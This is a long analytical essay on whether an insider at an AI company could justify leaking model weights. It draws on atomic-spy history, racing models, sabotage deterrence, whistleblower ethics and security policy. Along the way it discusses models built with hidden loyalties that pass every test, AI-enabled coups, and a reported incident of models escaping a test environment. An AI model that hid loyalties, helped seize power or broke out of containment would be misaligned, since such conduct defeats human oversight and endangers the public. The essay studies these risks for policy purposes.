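The leak still matters after the gap returns to its old size. Without it, the gap would have been 16 after two years instead of 8. Even at its old pace, the follower reaches every later level of capability a year sooner than it otherwise would have. By most estimates, the atomic spies saved the Soviet Union at least a year.

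For parity to last, the follower would have to gain 12 units a year too. That could happen if the leader is faster only because a better model helps with its research. Banerjee describes a hypothetical unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast and could do the same for a thief. But if the leader is also faster because it has more chips, as Liang's remarks suggest, the leak removes only part of its advantage.

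The example assumes a steady pace, but AI that does AI research could accelerate progress, and the side with more chips might then widen its lead within months. The example also assumes the follower has no other way to catch up. Chinese developers already learn from American models by distillation, and the best open-weight models trail released closed ones by only a few months, whereas the leader in the example is eight months ahead at its own pace. Leaking a model that the public can already use would therefore help the follower less than the table implies, though leaking a much stronger internal model could help it more.

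An insider who stayed in the job and leaked the newest model every two years would keep the gap from exceeding 8 units. Soviet intelligence had that kind of continuing access to Fuchs, but an AI company that noticed the first theft would try to prevent a second.

The example also assumes that the leader does not react. In *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast, it does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how, in that scenario, the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power and set off a sprint to copy and scale up the system. A fictional scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but a leader that has just lost its advantage has an obvious reason to hurry.

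A gap of 8 units could mean a slightly better office assistant or the ability to shut down a rival's power grid. Parity hardly matters if the practical difference is small, but if it is decisive, a follower that reaches parity for two years may have time to build defences it would otherwise never have had.

### Protection against a seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most detailed argument that one project should not get too far ahead. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Someone with enough AI workers and military robots could do without them.

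The report describes three ways this could go wrong. AI systems in an army or government might obey one leader regardless of the law. A developer might build in a secret loyalty, so that systems which passed every test later served its chief executive. A few people might keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

All three dangers grow when one project has a long lead. An auditor with weaker AI may be unable to find a loyalty that stronger AI has hidden. An army may have to buy from the only company whose systems are good enough, and then rely on that company to check them. Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher with a single frontier project, though still serious with several. If many people had the same capabilities, they could keep each other in check.

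Hall feared that America might turn fascist and use its nuclear monopoly to dictate to the world. The same fear about AI has a clearer mechanism, because AI could replace the people whose cooperation coups have always needed. An insider convinced by this argument might conclude that someone else should have the model weights.

Forethought instead recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent groups and protect their systems with strong security, even against their own senior executives. It wants the security partly because anyone with an unguarded copy of the model could use it for a coup.

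A leak to a foreign government would also do nothing to equip the courts, legislators and auditors who might stop an American coup. It could even make a coup easier. The report lists fear of rival states among the reasons a government might merge AI projects into one, and a crisis among the reasons an army might deploy AI without proper checks. A foreign power with equally capable AI might still stop the winner of a coup from dominating other countries, which is a real benefit, but it would not protect the people living under that winner.

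### Less time for safety

A developer with a lead can use some of that time for testing and still finish first. The leader in the example above could pause for almost a year and still be ahead, but a leak would leave it no time to spare.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

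Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster caused by any team at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *g*. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than *g* below the leader's level, *s*, which makes its chance of success just under *s* − *g*. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Cutting safety is worthwhile only if *s* − *g* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which happens when *s* is greater than *g*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *g*/*e*, the highest at which the second team has no reason to undercut it. If the gap is at least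 as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If a leak halves the gap, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. If the leak also raises enmity between the teams to 0.8, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. A leak that closed the gap would make disaster certain.

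The direction of that last result is more believable than its size, because the model has a single race that the tiniest advantage decides. Under those conditions, two equal teams keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until none is left.

Assadi applies the model to espionage and finds that spying makes things worse in three ways. It narrows the leader's lead over its rivals, increases enmity, and lets teams learn more about each other's progress, which usually adds to the danger in this model. He concludes that people who care about AI safety may have reason to oppose spying even if they do not mind which side wins.

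Whether a transfer of technology reduces enmity depends on how it happens. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could build trust and so reduce the risk. A government that chose to share might get that benefit, but a secret leak is more likely to destroy trust when the victim finds out, as Nunn May's did with the Americans.

Later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) complicates the point about information, finding public information less risky than private information overall. They found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. A leak that both sides know about is still the bad case, because both know it has brought them close.

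Assadi also describes a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which a close race can be safer. A follower that is far enough behind can only hope to win by abandoning safety, while a closer one might have a chance without doing so. A leak could therefore reduce the risk by narrowing the gap, but Assadi expects the extra enmity to outweigh this benefit.

All of this depends on assumptions that may not hold. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the original model assumes a disaster harms every team equally. That assumption fits an AI that escapes human control altogether, but not an accident that ruins one company. The model also lets teams choose only how much safety to give up. A commenter on Assadi's essay objected that a government that feared losing could also start a war or sabotage the leader. The commenter also asked how a leader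 would know it had time to spare if nobody could spy on anyone.

A real leader might not use its lead for safety, either. The leader in the model does so because, once it is sure of winning, it wants only to avoid disaster. An executive who wanted profit or power could use the time to get further ahead. The model counts a rival's success as a loss for the other teams, but it leaves out what the winner might do to everybody else, which is the danger that worries Forethought.

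The safety argument against leaking to a hostile power is therefore strong if the leader is reasonably careful, and weaker if the leader is reckless. Even with a reckless leader, the leak would add a second developer under pressure to hurry, and receiving stolen weights would not make that developer careful.

### Leaks and deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might be able to prevent a monopoly without equally good AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state which tries to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back because it knew rivals could wreck its project before it was finished.

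Their example of an escalation ladder begins with spying on developers' messages and devices. It then moves to covert acts, such as spoiling a training run so that the model turns out badly, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. They argue that huge data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, since burying them would add years of work and enormous costs.

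If deterrence works in this way, a leak meant to create a balance is largely unnecessary. A state with weaker models can restrain a stronger one as long as it can reach the stronger one's data centres. Hall had no such alternative in 1944, because the Soviet Union could not stop the Manhattan Project.

The leak might still make sabotage less likely at first, because a follower that had just received the leader's best model would have less reason to fear being left behind. But the leader would now have a reason to attack the follower, particularly if the follower was also building large data centres. Something similar happened to Iran, where technology from an insider brought the country close enough to a bomb to provoke attacks but did not give it a bomb to deter them.

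Hendrycks and colleagues rank the theft of model weights at the same level of escalation as covert attacks on training. A government whose best model was leaked might therefore treat the leak as sabotage by a rival state, even if one employee had acted alone and on principle. In a crisis, the government would have to guess at the insider's motive.

Leaked weights are also hard to sabotage. Training a frontier model takes an enormous site that satellites can see, whereas copies of a finished model can be stored in many places. The leader could destroy the chips the follower uses to run the model, but it could never be sure it had destroyed every copy.

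Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal that no crisis has tested. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that something like it may be the default, but describes how sabotage could escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing. A secret leak would undermine that, because the leading power would misjudge how strong its rival had become.

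Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to focus on stopping terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders rather than on keeping every secret from a rival superpower. They think the public release of weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat" than theft by a rival state. They also think security strong enough to keep every secret from a superpower is implausible and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

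### What a public leak adds

A public leak gives the model to the rival and to everyone else. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that keeping a model private delays only those who have no other way to get something similar, so they gain most from a leak. States and organised criminal groups can steal a model, distil one or use a foreign substitute. Small companies and volunteers who defend software often can't, and casual attackers usually have the fewest options.

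In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate of *λ* per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. That chance also measures how much a public release would add. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of defenders and nearly all casual attackers.

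On these figures, a public leak would help defenders more than hostile states, and would most help people who could not otherwise have mounted an attack. The rates are assumed rather than measured, and the model was built for deliberate releases. Commey finds that each of four policies, from tight control to almost unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions. The order of benefit is still a problem for an insider who publishes weights to restrain a powerful rival, because the leak would change that rival's position less than a casual criminal's.

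Some models are safer if defenders get them first. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a frontier model to a small group of large American firms to help them fix their software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that these firms roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms that the project's terms excluded. They had found many more flaws than they had disclosed, so fixing flaws may now take longer than finding them. If the model had leaked publicly then, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws before the firms had fixed them.

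The result also supports the insider's complaint. A private company had decided which firms got access, and those firms became safer than the others. A leak to China would have helped Chinese firms repair their software, but it would also have helped Chinese hackers.

Domestic auditors and rival companies could all download publicly leaked weights, so a public leak could address Forethought's worry better than a leak to one government. But law-abiding organisations may refuse to use stolen weights, as Stanford did when it held back its own version of Llama, while criminals would use them readily. Few of the people who downloaded the model could improve on it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander recalls once fearing that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory, before it was clear how much computing power training would take.

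### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Developers argued over many of these questions in July and August 2026, though they were discussing deliberate releases. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had come close to matching the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

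The letter argues that open models increase competition and let customers control their own data and systems. It also argues that defenders need models of similar strength to the advanced AI attackers will use, and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that its developer has missed. It warns that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology with a few providers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a related argument four days later, presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments.

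Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban and agreed that harmless open models are a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He said it didn't matter whether that government published its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one "trained in secret" for its army and security services. His second fear was misuse by anyone, which is harder to prevent once weights are public because nobody can withdraw them.

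Amodei therefore wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

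Both sides had money at stake. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that these developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that free AI "should be great for chips". These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show which side is right.

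On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes a position between them. He values open weights because they are the only way for people to truly own the AI they depend on, but he doubts that publishing ever stronger models can continue for long. He would wait to restrict them because he expects AI to cause small disasters before large ones, and governments to react quickly to the first small one. He admits the plan could fail if AI improved so fast that the first biological attack was catastrophic.

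The letter's argument is stronger for software, at least once defenders have had time to use a new model, because a fix can reach millions of computers quickly. Amodei's argument is stronger for biology, where defence is much slower than attack. The answer therefore depends on what a particular model can do, which is a good reason to test it before release.

A company that publishes weights can first test the model, withhold it if the results are bad, and warn the people who need to prepare, but a leaker skips these steps. Even the letter defending open weights does not extend its argument to theft. It says that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns" and that the law should deal with them.

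## Whether one insider should make the decision

An insider who leaks without those tests and warnings also decides alone for everyone the technology could harm. The insider has to choose before anyone knows the results, and luck can make a reckless leak end well or a careful one end badly, so the outcome doesn't show whether the choice was right.

### The case for acting alone

Suppose an insider has good reason to think her employer will use a monopoly to attack or dominate other people. She has complained to managers and officials, and nobody has acted. She will earn nothing from a leak and may go to prison for it. Most of the people in danger live abroad, and nobody asked them whether one country or company should have such power over them.

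That last point is hard to answer. Elected governments decided to keep the bomb secret from Moscow, which is a good reply to a British or American physicist who thought he knew better, but a poor one to someone in Leningrad who could not vote in Britain or America. The political theorist Michael Walzer gives the insider some support in *Just and Unjust Leaks*, where he compares stopping an illegal and immoral government operation to stopping a massacre, which anyone who can should do.

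But a massacre is already happening, whereas the harm an insider expects from a monopoly is usually a forecast. Her willingness to suffer for acting on that forecast shows that she believes it, but it could still be wrong.

### Objections to acting alone

The insider has broken a promise. She chose to take the job, and her colleagues shared the secret because she agreed to keep it. The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks this objection to leaking is serious but not decisive. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), she argues that how strongly a promise binds a person depends partly on what it commits them to do, so a duty to report grave abuses can outweigh a promise of secrecy.

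The insider also does not answer to the people she puts at risk. Hall, for example, did not consult the Poles, who would live next to Stalin's nuclear-armed Soviet Union. *Against Moral Absolutism* (Sagar 2015) contrasts an official who reveals secrets with a conscript who objects to fighting. The official volunteered for the job, and other citizens may bear the consequences of the leak, so an appeal to personal conscience is not enough. Walzer adds that officials have analysts to advise them and colleagues watching them, while an insider usually worries alone. The insider is unaccountable to foreigners even if a monopolist is just as unaccountable to them.

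An insider also cannot undo a leak, but if she waits, she can usually still leak later. This is a strong reason to wait for better evidence, unless she is about to lose her access or the monopolist is about to act.

Finally, the insider seldom knows what the recipient will do. She has seen her employer's faults firsthand but knows the recipient mostly by reputation, so she is likely to compare the two unfairly.

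### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group of honest and unselfish insiders will tend to leak too often, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose many people can each take a step that affects everybody, and each will take it if it seems beneficial overall. Some overestimate the benefit and others underestimate it. Because one person is enough to make it happen, the decision falls to whoever rates the benefit highest, and that person has probably overestimated it. The curse is named after the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

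If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose 2,000 insiders could each leak a model that ought to stay secret. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a leak is justified, and anyone who concludes this goes ahead. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or about 86 per cent. With 200 insiders it would be 18 per cent.

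Nobody knows the real value of *p*. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees, and few of them were trying to balance power, so the figure may be too high. But the project was so large that this small fraction still included both Fuchs and Hall.

The chance of a mistake also depends on how harmful the leak would be. Bostrom and colleagues consider a step whose harm equals one standard deviation of people's errors, roughly the size of a typical misjudgement. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step beneficial, and with only four people there is about an even chance that somebody takes it. Each person's chance falls to 0.1 per cent only if the step is about three times as harmful. The 86 per cent in the example therefore applies to a leak that nearly everyone can see is a bad idea.

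An insider who knows about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it, as a sensible bidder allows for the winner's curse at an auction. She should ask how good the leak would probably be if everyone else who could have leaked had considered it and decided against it. The more such people there are, the stronger the case needs to look before she acts.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people hold back enough to cancel the bias. People could pool their information, adjust their own estimates, or leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution, even if they privately disagree with it. Insiders will find it difficult to pool information because discussing a possible leak with colleagues is risky, as Hall found with his roommate.

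### When insiders think alike

The 86 per cent figure depends on the insiders judging independently. But colleagues read the same memos and hear the same rumours, so they often make the same mistakes. The table varies how far the 2,000 insiders think alike, with each person's chance of error fixed at 0.1 per cent.

| How the insiders judge | Independent judgements | Chance of at least one mistaken leak |
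|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 2,000 | 86% |
| In teams of 20 that always agree | 100 | 10% |
| All alike | 1 | 0.1% |

When insiders' judgments are correlated, a mistaken leak is less likely, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. If a dozen engineers believe the same false report about their chief executive, the twelfth engineer's agreement adds almost no evidence, and a vote would not catch the error. A shared bias can also favour silence. A company that hires people who admire its founders may employ nobody who would recognise that the founders had become dangerous.

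### When doing nothing is dangerous

If the monopoly really is about to cause a disaster that a leak would prevent, having many insiders is an advantage. If each of the 2,000 independently has only a 0.1 per cent chance of recognising the danger and acting, there is again an 86 per cent chance that at least one does.

This is a fair reply to the curse, but it helps only an insider who is right about the danger. Estimates of danger also contain errors, and the insider most alarmed by their employer has probably overestimated the threat. If the status quo is dangerous, a leak has a lower standard to meet, but the insider is no better at judging whether it meets that standard.

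Official channels have a similar weakness. If several officials must all approve a warning, the most reluctant one decides. If five officials each wrongly and independently refuse one time in five, a justified warning would fail about 67 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and treat it as the same problem in reverse. The unilateralist's curse may also have caused the danger the insider wants to prevent. If several companies could build a risky system and only the most optimistic goes ahead, an insider at that company is objecting to its unilateral decision.

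Some historical cases are awkward for the principle of conformity. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders affected by the decision. They also say that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of defiance.

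Ellsberg's success is weak support for leaking a weapon, though, because he gave the public something to read and argue about. A closer precedent is the *Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism in 1979. They thought that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Several governments had kept the mechanism secret, but one magazine was enough to release it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

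### Conditions for revealing a secret

Philosophers have worked out conditions for leaking government secrets, mainly in response to Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. Sagar would require clear and convincing evidence that officials are abusing public authority, by which he means breaking the law. He would also require that the disclosure not burden national security disproportionately and that the leaker use the least drastic means. He wants these limits because the leaker acts for citizens who "have not authorized him to do so".

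Delmas is more permissive. She would allow a leak if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing or policies, even legal ones, that the public ought to debate. The leaker must first try lawful routes, unless they would be useless, and take care to limit the harm. Delmas thinks Snowden can reasonably claim to have met these conditions, partly because earlier employees had complained through official channels and suffered for it. One of them, Thomas Drake, was charged under the Espionage Act. Sagar thinks Snowden failed because all three branches of government had approved the programmes. *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015), published in Ethics & International Affairs, argues that this verdict rests on a caricature of Snowden.

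Sagar and Delmas also disagree about whether leakers may remain anonymous. According to Noden (2016), in *Politics*, Sagar wants leakers to identify themselves so that the public can examine their motives. Delmas would allow anonymity because the penalties can be so heavy. Walzer agrees with Sagar about leakers who claim to be practising civil disobedience, and adds that such a leaker must not give secret documents to people whose later behaviour she cannot be reasonably confident about.

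### From revealing a wrong to handing over a capability

These conditions do not extend easily to a transfer of technology. The argument for disclosure is that citizens need information to judge what a government does in their name, but they can judge a plan to use a weapon without knowing how to build one. Delmas similarly distinguishes whistleblowers, who challenge how a state uses its power, from spies, who undermine the resources it needs to protect itself. She takes her account of spying from the legal scholar Youngjae Lee, who thinks even spying is sometimes justified.

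An insider who transfers a capability therefore needs a different justification, and the most promising one is defence of others. Someone who learns that a neighbour is planning an attack may certainly warn the victim. Giving the victim a gun is more serious, and is acceptable only if the attack is likely, a warning and a call to the police would not be enough, the gun would arrive in time to help, and the victim can be trusted to use it only in defence.

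A leak of technology will rarely pass these tests. Sagar requires leakers to use the least drastic means, which nearly always means revealing the danger rather than supplying the weapon. Delmas wants leakers to edit out harmful details, but in a weapon design those are the details the recipient wants. Walzer's warning about recipients also matters more here, because a careless or aggressive government could use the bomb, a much greater harm than a newspaper carelessly publishing a name.

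Secrecy also makes a transfer harder to defend. Walzer thinks a whistleblower takes a moral risk and is justified only if her fellow citizens later agree with her. Citizens can't judge a transfer to a rival that they don't know about, and Hall's fellow citizens had to wait half a century to learn of his.

The type of government matters too. Delmas thinks people owe the most respect to a democracy's decisions about power, since citizens made those decisions together, and little or none to a tyranny's. On that view, a Soviet physicist who leaked to Washington would have had less to justify than Hall did. Judging insiders only by whether they would have leaked in either direction misses this difference.

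### Hall and an imagined AI employee

Hall wanted no money, and he had reason to worry about people outside the United States who had no say in its policy. Public disclosure was not a reasonable option in October 1944 because it would have alerted Germany and Japan. Lawful persuasion would probably have failed, as it did for Bohr, although Hall is not known to have tried it.

Hall's case is much weaker on the other conditions. He feared what America might become after a future depression, which falls far short of clear evidence of a planned attack, and he later said he had thought the danger would probably never arise. He trusted a dictatorship that he had badly misjudged. He could perhaps have justified a milder step, warning the Russians that the bomb existed. By Martin Deutsch's account, most people at Los Alamos thought the Russians should know this. If they had voted, they might have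 favoured telling them that much, though many would surely have wanted Roosevelt to do it. There is no sign that a majority would have supported giving Stalin the plutonium design, as Hall did.

An engineer at an AI company might fear that its executives will use an unreleased model to seize power. If her evidence is a few worrying remarks and a rumour that all her colleagues have heard, the curse fully applies, and she should look for better evidence. If she has found written orders to build a secret loyalty to the chief executive into systems for the army, she has strong grounds to tell the authorities, and to go to the press if they do nothing. A company can't claim the democratic authority that Delmas and Sagar respect in an elected government. The plan also depends on secrecy, so exposing it might be enough to stop it.

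Giving the weights to a foreign government would be much harder to defend, because it would do little for the people the executives meant to rule. Publishing the weights would also arm criminals. Her case for handing over the weights would be strongest if the authorities could not confirm the hidden loyalty without examining the model and the company refused to let them. She might then be justified in giving a copy to an investigator who answered to a court and could keep it secure. She would still be breaking her promise and probably the law, but she would know who had the model and why, and someone else would decide what happened next.

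## What AI developers can do about leaks of this kind

The security officers at Los Alamos opened letters and listened to telephone calls, but according to Wellerstein they caught no spies there. A defector's papers exposed Nunn May in Canada, and decrypted cables led investigators to Fuchs and Hall years after the secrets had reached Moscow.

The Manhattan Project needed rare experts quickly, so it could not be selective. In July 1943 General Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother had both been communists, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". AI companies compete for a similarly small group of experts.

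### Vetting by belief or nationality

A ban on communists would have stopped most of the atomic spies. Fuchs and Nunn May had belonged to the party, and Hall to its youth league. But the ban would also have excluded the director of Los Alamos and many others who kept the secret. Suppose 200 of a project's 2,000 employees share a suspect belief, and two of those 200 will leak. Rejecting all 200 prevents both leaks but also excludes 198 people who would not have leaked.

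An AI company would have more trouble deciding which belief to look for. Fear that a few people will control AI is common and respectable, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues publicly against that. People with this fear are also the most likely to report an executive who really is planning to seize power. Beliefs also change after hiring. Hall seems to have started worrying about how America would use the bomb after he arrived at Los Alamos.

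Nationality is easier to check but a worse guide. Screening by nationality would have drawn attention to Ding at Google, but not to Hall and Greenglass, who were American, or Nunn May and Norwood, who were British. It would also be a huge burden. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and a standard US government background check, which covers criminal records, finances and personal contacts, can take months or years for each person.

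*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes federal vetting, security clearances and continuous training for people who work on the most dangerous models, with much lighter rules for everyone else. This is more practical than vetting a whole company. Such checks might find debts or a hidden foreign employer but would probably miss an idealist with a clean record.

### Limiting who can copy the weights

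A company can control access without knowing what anyone believes. Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that most of the work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tightened its controls after Snowden's leaks. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, said the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". Two authorised people must now approve decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks. The agency also watches for unusual behaviour by its staff and runs independent audits.

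Such rules could make a mistaken leak much less likely. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance of at least one mistaken leak among 2,000 insiders was 86 per cent. If only 50 of them had access, the chance would be about 5 per cent. If a leak also needed two willing people among those 50, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The last figure is optimistic, because colleagues who share a grievance may act together. A dishonest employee might also persuade an honest one to approve a request that looks routine.

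Logging, or keeping a record of who opened or copied what, is better at identifying leakers than at stopping them. In 2017, four years after Edward Snowden's leaks, an NSA contractor named Reality Winner printed a classified report and mailed it to a news website. Records showed that only six people had printed the report, and the FBI soon arrested her, but the website already had it. The risk of being identified should deter a thief who hopes to get rich more than an idealist who expects to go to prison.

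AI companies have adopted some of these measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Shortly before, however, it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was restricting sensitive projects to small groups and using fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. Prosecutors say that Alfozan still hid a recorder in an OpenAI meeting room in 2026.

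Controls also need to cover people who are not employees, since the Llama and Miqu leaks and the unauthorised use of Mythos all seem to have involved approved users, customers or contractors. Researchers who move to a rival will always take some ideas with them, whatever the access rules.

Restricting the most powerful model to a few people also means that fewer could notice its misuse, and it makes an insider's fear of a secret monopoly more reasonable. A company could reduce this problem by applying the same approval rules and logs to its senior executives and letting someone outside the company inspect the records.

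### Lawful ways to report a danger

An employee who can report a danger safely has less reason to leak. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some AI employees who report dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report violations of the law, including a developer's false statements about catastrophic risk, to the authorities. Employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents may also report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law.

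The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping control. An executive's use of a model to help him take power doesn't fit any of these categories. An employee could still report evidence of an illegal plot as a violation of the law, but not a mere concern that the company is becoming too powerful.

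California's SB 53 does not cover contractors or explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though the employee can also sue. A task force set up by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

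The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform the board every quarter. But LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a reported risk if nobody has broken the law. That is a serious weakness, because an insider whose warning leads to no action may feel more justified in leaking.

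The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not it is illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the need with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

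The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology. Such a law could have helped Frits Veerman, who reported Khan in the 1970s and then lost his job. Colleagues who notice a leak may be the best defence against it, but only if they can report it safely.

Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026, though two senators had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would cover contractors. The AI Whistleblower Initiative warns that the original bill could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models.

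Protection is broader in the European Union. Its whistleblowing rules cover employees, former workers, job applicants, contractors and suppliers, and since 2 August 2026 they have explicitly applied to violations of the EU's AI Act (Koivula and Koch's guide to the rules). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people who work with AI developers report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The Commission promises to say within fourteen working days whether it can handle a case, and normally to report on any follow-up within three months (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

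A person may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. They may reveal a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. An employee could therefore describe a secret loyalty in a model, but would almost never have grounds to publish its weights.

The EU rules also have gaps. They exclude some national security matters, and countries apply them differently. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the rules cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. Those models are the most likely to worry someone who fears a secret monopoly.

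There is no good evidence yet on whether reporting channels reduce leaks at AI companies. The best-known success is a US financial whistleblower programme, which has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. It shows that insiders will use a channel that gets results, but the programme also pays them rewards, and most of them probably would never have leaked a technology. Snowden's case suggests that a bad channel can encourage leaks, though the evidence for this is largely his own explanation of his conduct.

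### Checks from outside the company

A company could also address the fear of a secret monopoly by publishing who may use its strongest internal models and for what. It might, for example, forbid executives to use them for political campaigns, and let outside evaluators check the logs and test the models for hidden loyalties. Employees would then have an alternative to trusting the chief executive or stealing the model.

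Current law does only part of this. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make large developers publish and follow safety frameworks and create a system of licensed outside verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). It would also let the government suspend internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill was still in committee in September.

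Outside verifiers need independence as well as access. Gabriel Weil, cited in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, objects that a verifier paid by the developer has an incentive to grade leniently. An employee who already distrusts the company would have little reason to believe such a verifier.

### Kokotajlo's case for openness without the weights

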